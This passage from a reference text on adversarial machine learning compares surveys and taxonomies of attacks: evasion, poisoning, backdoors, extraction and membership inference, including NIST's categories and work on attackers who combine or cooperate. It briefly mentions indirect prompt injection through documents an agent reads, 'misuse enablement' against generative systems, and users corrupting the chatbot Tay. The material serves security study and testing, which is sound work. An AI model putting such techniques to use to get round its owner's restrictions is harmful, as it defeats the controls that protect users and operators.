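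The usual attack budgets don't allow architectures to be compared across types of data. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 3% of its range, a text attack may replace nine words in a review of 71, and a graph attack may change 5% of the edges. There is no way to convert one of these budgets into another. Even among images, a smaller L∞ budget can allow a larger L2 change. A budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows an L2 length of 6.1, while 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows only 1.7. Metattack lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy on Cora-ML by about 8 points, and AutoAttack lowered that of Madry's image classifier by 43, but this difference doesn't show that graph networks are more robust. One possible common scale is how far an attacker can go before the correct answer itself changes. Human ratings of altered texts provide this limit for text, and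 artificial graphs with known classes provide it for graphs.

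## Surveys and taxonomies of threat models

Researchers have long tried to sort attacks into a common scheme. Every scheme leaves something out, and what it leaves out usually depends on the examples its designers had in mind. The oldest scheme still in use had a spam filter as its main example.

### From spam filters to the learning pipeline

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described an attack along three axes, each with two values:

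- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack works on a model that has finished training.
- Specificity. A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, such as one company's emails, and an indiscriminate attack accepts any.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the model. An availability attack causes so many errors of all kinds that the model becomes useless.

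The axes give eight kinds of attack. In one causative, indiscriminate attack on availability, a spammer fills spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on that spam starts to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues trace this attack to Nelson and colleagues in 2008.

The scheme separates poisoning from evasion well, but it hardly distinguishes between evasion attacks. It classifies FGSM, a printed patch and a misspelled film review all as exploratory integrity attacks. It has no axis for the attacker's knowledge or the size of the change to the input. The original version also had no category for attacks that only extract information.

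Papernot and colleagues added the attacker's knowledge to the taxonomy in 2015, in the paper that introduced JSMA. They ranked goals by increasing difficulty: lowering the model's confidence, causing any error, causing a chosen error, and causing inputs from one chosen class to be classified as another. They ranked knowledge from full access to the architecture and training data down to a few examples of inputs and outputs. In a later survey, they placed attacks along the path that data takes through a system. For a road sign, this path runs from the physical sign to the camera's pixels, the network's output and the car's brakes. An attacker with a sticker can alter the sign but may be unable to edit the pixels, and Barreno's axes do not include this difference.

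The ranking of goals is still defined for models that return a class. It does not cover an attacker who wants an autoencoder to reconstruct a different picture, and it covers a speech attack that produces a chosen sentence only if every possible sentence counts as a class.

### Sorting by task, data or attack

Akhtar and Mian organised their 2018 survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision by task. According to He and colleagues, it summarises 12 attacks on classifiers and then turns to autoencoders, generative models, recurrent networks and other targets. This arrangement makes classification the normal case and everything else an extension of it. The survey also leaves out graphs and most text.

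Xu, Ma and colleagues organised their 2019 review by data type, covering images, graphs and text. This gives graph networks their own part and makes the difference between continuous and discrete inputs clear. Autoencoders are harder to place because they can work on images, text or sensor data and are distinguished by their output. Tabular data also falls outside the three types. In 2025 Dyrmishi and colleagues published a systematic review of the previously scattered literature on attacks on tabular models. They categorised the attacks by strategy and examined how far each deals with practical constraints, such as whether an altered row is possible.

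He et al. sorted 245 publications by attack type: model extraction, model inversion (which recovers information about the training data), poisoning, and adversarial attacks on trained models. About 47% of the papers covered adversarial attacks. The survey discusses these first for images and convolutional networks, where most of the development had taken place, and then for other fields and models.

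Sorting by attack type splits up the work on a single architecture. He et al. discuss Nettack under poisoning, so a reader who looks only under adversarial attacks would miss it, even though the same altered edges can fool a network without retraining. Their comparison of ten poisoning attacks includes one on a graph model, but lists its dataset as MNIST and its application as images. Their method of collecting papers may also have made graphs less visible, since the conferences they name are in artificial intelligence, security and software engineering, whereas Nettack appeared at a data-mining conference.

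The table compares how these surveys and the 2025 NIST report treat the six architectures. A dash means the architecture has no category or list entry of its own, though it may be mentioned in passing.

| Architecture | Akhtar and Mian | Xu, Ma and colleagues | He and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | – | Listed as a target | Only as a generic deep network | Evasion, recovery of training data |
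| Convolutional | Main subject | Main target for images | Main subject | Evasion, backdoors |
| Recurrent | Brief | Main target for text | Named as a target | Only through speech and text |
| Graph | – | One of three main parts | Under poisoning | Property inference |
| Autoencoder | Brief | – | – | Named as an intrusion detector |
| GAN | Brief, with other generative models | As an attack tool | Named as a target | Property inference, and as a type of generative AI |

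Surveys cover autoencoders and GANs the least, partly because of notation. In their formulas for attacks on images, He and colleagues define the model as a function from an input to one of k classes, a definition that cannot express an attack on a reconstruction. Another reason is that GANs appear in this literature both as targets and as tools, so a survey can mention them often but cover attacks on them only briefly.

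Surveys also go out of date quickly. The number of papers that He and colleagues found grew by 94% in 2017, 66% in 2018 and 61% in 2019, a fivefold increase in three years.

### Goals and capabilities in the NIST report

Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify the earlier schemes in a standard vocabulary. They circulated a draft of an earlier edition of their taxonomy in March 2023. The March 2025 edition divides AI systems into predictive systems, which return a class or a number, and generative systems, which produce content. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

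For predictive systems, there are three goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its task in a way that serves the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. To achieve these goals, an attacker may draw on six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or changing training examples.
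- Model control: changing the model's parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates when several parties train a model together.
- Testing data control: changing the inputs of the finished model.
- Label limit: having no control over the labels of the training examples.
- Source code control: changing the training code or a library it uses, such as the random number generator.
- Query access: sending inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores.

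Label limit differs from the other items on this list because it restricts the attacker. It marks clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not assign the labels. For example, antivirus software may label the files that a malware author submits.

Several attacks from earlier sections fit the scheme easily:

| Attack | Goal | Capability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a photograph | Integrity | Testing data control | Evasion |
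| Square Attack | Integrity | Query access | Black-box evasion |
| A trigger patch in training images and later inputs | Integrity | Training and testing data control | Backdoor poisoning |
| Sponge examples | Availability | Query access | Energy-latency attack |
| Testing whether a patient's record was in the training data | Privacy | Query access | Membership inference |

The report classifies attackers' knowledge using the usual white-box, grey-box and black-box levels. The grey-box level covers very different situations. In evasion attacks, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data can do almost everything a white-box attacker can, while one who knows the architecture but not the weights has to train a surrogate.

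Attackers of generative systems have the same three goals and a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. The list of attacker capabilities shrinks to four. Training data control, model control and query access remain, and the new one is resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs.

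The report gives each class of attack an identifier, and the numbering shows how hard it is to separate goals from methods. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. The last of these headings describes the attacker's route rather than a goal. Clean-label poisoning has one identifier, listed under two goals. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on a page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, so parts of the numbering may change.

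The scheme does not record the perturbation budget. An L∞ attack with ε = 8/255 and one with ε = 80/255 have the same class, goal, capability and knowledge, although the second can make a picture unrecognisable. A bank can use the taxonomy to decide which kinds of attack to consider, but two laboratories cannot use it alone to check that they have tested the same thing.

### Metattack and the kitten picture

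Metattack, an attack on graph networks, seems simple to classify at first. It is data poisoning because it changes the graph's edges before training, which requires control of the training data. It is grey-box because the attacker knows the graph but not the target's weights, and trains a surrogate. Its goal is an availability breakdown because it aims to lower the network's accuracy on all nodes.

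Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as inserting or changing training samples, a definition that fits graph attacks awkwardly because an edge is not a sample. One defence they describe removes any sample that lowers accuracy when added to the training set. A graph has no self-contained samples to remove, since deleting a suspicious node also deletes its links to legitimate nodes. Metattack leaves all labels unchanged, so it also meets the definition of clean-label poisoning and could be given either category's identifier.

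A larger problem is separating training-time attacks from test-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that only backdoor attacks require control of both training and testing data. Attacks on a citation network do not fit this rule, because training and prediction use the same graph. Nettack can be a poisoning attack or an evasion attack, depending on whether the operator retrains the model on the altered graph.

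The latent-code attack of Kos and colleagues, in which a picture of a kitten decodes into a payment request, fits the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues less well. The goal is clearly an integrity violation. An autoencoder that produces images belongs with the generative systems, but the attacker capabilities listed for those systems don't include testing data control. The closest entry is resource control, because the attacker changes something that the system will read. The taxonomy links this capability to indirect prompt injection, which relies on planted instructions, and the kitten picture contains none. The attack uses a perturbation computed from the encoder's gradients, as evasion does, but Vassilev and colleagues define evasion by a change in classification, and this attack changes the decoded image.

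The split between predictive and generative systems puts attacks that use the same method into different categories. It suits language models better than autoencoders and GANs, because attackers mostly write text to attack language models but use gradients to attack the other two. Vassilev and colleagues name GANs as an example of generative AI, but the diagrams and most of the attacks in the chapter concern language models.

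### Different meanings of the same words

One aim of the NIST report by Vassilev et al. was to establish a shared vocabulary, which is needed because existing works classify the same attacks differently. He et al. allow a black-box attacker to know the architecture and training settings, as long as the attacker cannot compute the target's gradients directly. Vassilev et al. would call this attacker grey-box. He et al. also describe adversarial examples as a violation of availability, whereas Vassilev et al. classify them as a violation of integrity. Combining paper counts from the two works would therefore mix inconsistent categories.

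"Adaptive" also has two senses. In most work on robustness, and in this reference, an adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, object that this misuses a term from security research, where an adaptive attacker is one who changes later queries in response to earlier answers. They assume that every serious attacker knows the defence, and call the others naive. Their definition includes Square Attack, even against a network with no defence, but excludes an attack that someone computes on a surrogate with the same defence as the target and then sends without further adjustment.

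### Attackers who cooperate

The schemes described so far cover one attacker with one goal. Duddu and colleagues studied what happens when two attackers cooperate. For instance, an attacker who searches for an adversarial example may send thousands of queries and throw away all the answers except the last. A second attacker who wants to copy the model could use those answers as training data, so the two have a reason to trade or share the cost.

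Their threat model has seven parts: the attacker's role, objective, knowledge of the model, knowledge of the data, number of queries, use of feedback, and willingness to break the rules of the role. The eight roles range from the owner of the raw data to the client who queries the finished model. These roles are more precise than "training data control" because they distinguish a person who contributes a few records from the company that assembles the whole dataset.

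Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers in which poisoning makes a later attack on the trained model stronger, and 12 in which one attack on a trained model helps another. Of the 28, only three concern evasion, while seven concern reconstructing training data, seven making the model treat groups of people differently, five membership inference, five inferring properties of the training data, and three inferring a person's sensitive attributes. These add up to 30 because one paper counts in three categories. Copying a model and then attacking the copy, the combination most familiar from evasion research, belongs to the group of 12.

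Duddu and colleagues predict that one attack will help another if the first increases a factor that the second relies on. Extraction, for example, produces a model that behaves like the target, which is useful for property inference. They tested this on celebrity photographs, where the attacker had to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the training images. Using models trained without querying the target, the attacker guessed correctly 70% of the time on average. Using models extracted from the target, the attacker was correct 98% of the time when the architectures differed and 99% when they matched.

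They also predicted that poisoning would make extraction less effective, because rare poisoned examples are hard to copy. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a copy made with 25,000 queries fell from 56.1% to 34.8% at the lowest rate of poisoning. But the target's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 33.7%, so the copy was no less accurate than the target. The two models also agreed less often, with agreement falling from 66.6% to 40.1%, which is better evidence for the prediction.

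One person could carry out both steps in any of these experiments, so the results are better evidence about combining attacks than about cooperation between criminals. They still expose a gap in the taxonomies. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack, but their scheme puts each step in a separate class and has no entry for the sequence.

### The draft of November 2026

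NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 report on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by using tools and acting on the results, and on ways to limit the damage. It indexes these attacks separately. The announcement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

The change of emphasis is considerable, since the 2025 edition's section on the security of agents shared a single page with a section on benchmarks. Vassilev and colleagues still arrange the draft by type of learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Agents are hard to fit into such a scheme, much as graphs are. A web page that an agent reads in one step can shape what it does many steps later, so a single altered input may affect data, instructions and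 actions together.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A taxonomy can give an attack a place without showing that anyone would carry it out. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on adversarial examples studied a situation that hardly ever occurs. They sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to use:

- Indistinguishable changes: a person comparing the two versions would see no difference. Small Lp budgets are meant to represent this case.
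- Content-preserving changes: the difference may be visible, but the content must survive, as when someone alters a pirated film to get it past a copyright filter.
- Non-suspicious inputs: anything that would not alarm a bystander, such as a sticker that looks like decoration.
- Content-constrained inputs: anything that still does its job, such as malware that runs or spam that sells.
- Unconstrained inputs: anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

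They found no convincing example of a real attacker confined to the first group. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over instead of adding an invisible perturbation. An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need a perturbation either, because any classifier that gets some ordinary test images wrong can be fooled with those images.

Apruzzese and colleagues make a related criticism in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They want researchers to model whole systems, including the parts that use no machine learning, and to account for what an attack costs. Their best-known evidence is the commercial phishing detector described at the start of this reference, where the attackers used simple image edits. This evidence is weaker than the title suggests because the sample contained only pages the detector had marked as uncertain. A successful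 gradient attack can make a detector confidently wrong, and the sample would have excluded such a page.

Other incidents in Vassilev and colleagues' report support the critics. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later accused a man of using wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud. Known poisoning incidents were just as simple. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day by talking to it. Both systems kept learning from new data after release, which gave outsiders the access to training data that poisoning requires.

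Researchers have also succeeded with more sophisticated attacks on commercial products. One team trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from the copy to evade the real filter. Another found a universal evasion attack on Cylance's malware detector. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

Grosse and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with survey answers from 271 practitioners who build AI systems in industry. Every threat model applied to some system in use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information, such as access to training data or to the model, that outsiders seldom have.

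The usual reply is that a worst-case test has a different purpose from a forecast. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but still justify white-box attacks as tests of the worst case. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less and is limited to the same changes. But a defence that withstands the less informed attacker may not withstand the fully informed one, as Defense-GAN showed. Attackers' current methods are also a poor guide to what they will do after a defence improves. Someone who can get past a detector by cropping a logo has no reason to compute a gradient, but might have a reason if cropping stopped working.

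This addresses Grosse and colleagues' concern better than Gilmer and colleagues', because white-box access is the worst case for what the attacker knows, but the budget still limits what the attacker can change. Testing a network at ε = 8/255 doesn't test it against a cropped logo, a wig or a mask. Carlini and colleagues' argument for small budgets justifies rejecting a defence that fails under them, but not trusting one that passes. To justify that trust, a tester has to allow the changes a real attacker would make and search them with full knowledge of the model. CaFA's attacks on tabular data come close, since they combine gradients with rules about which rows can exist.
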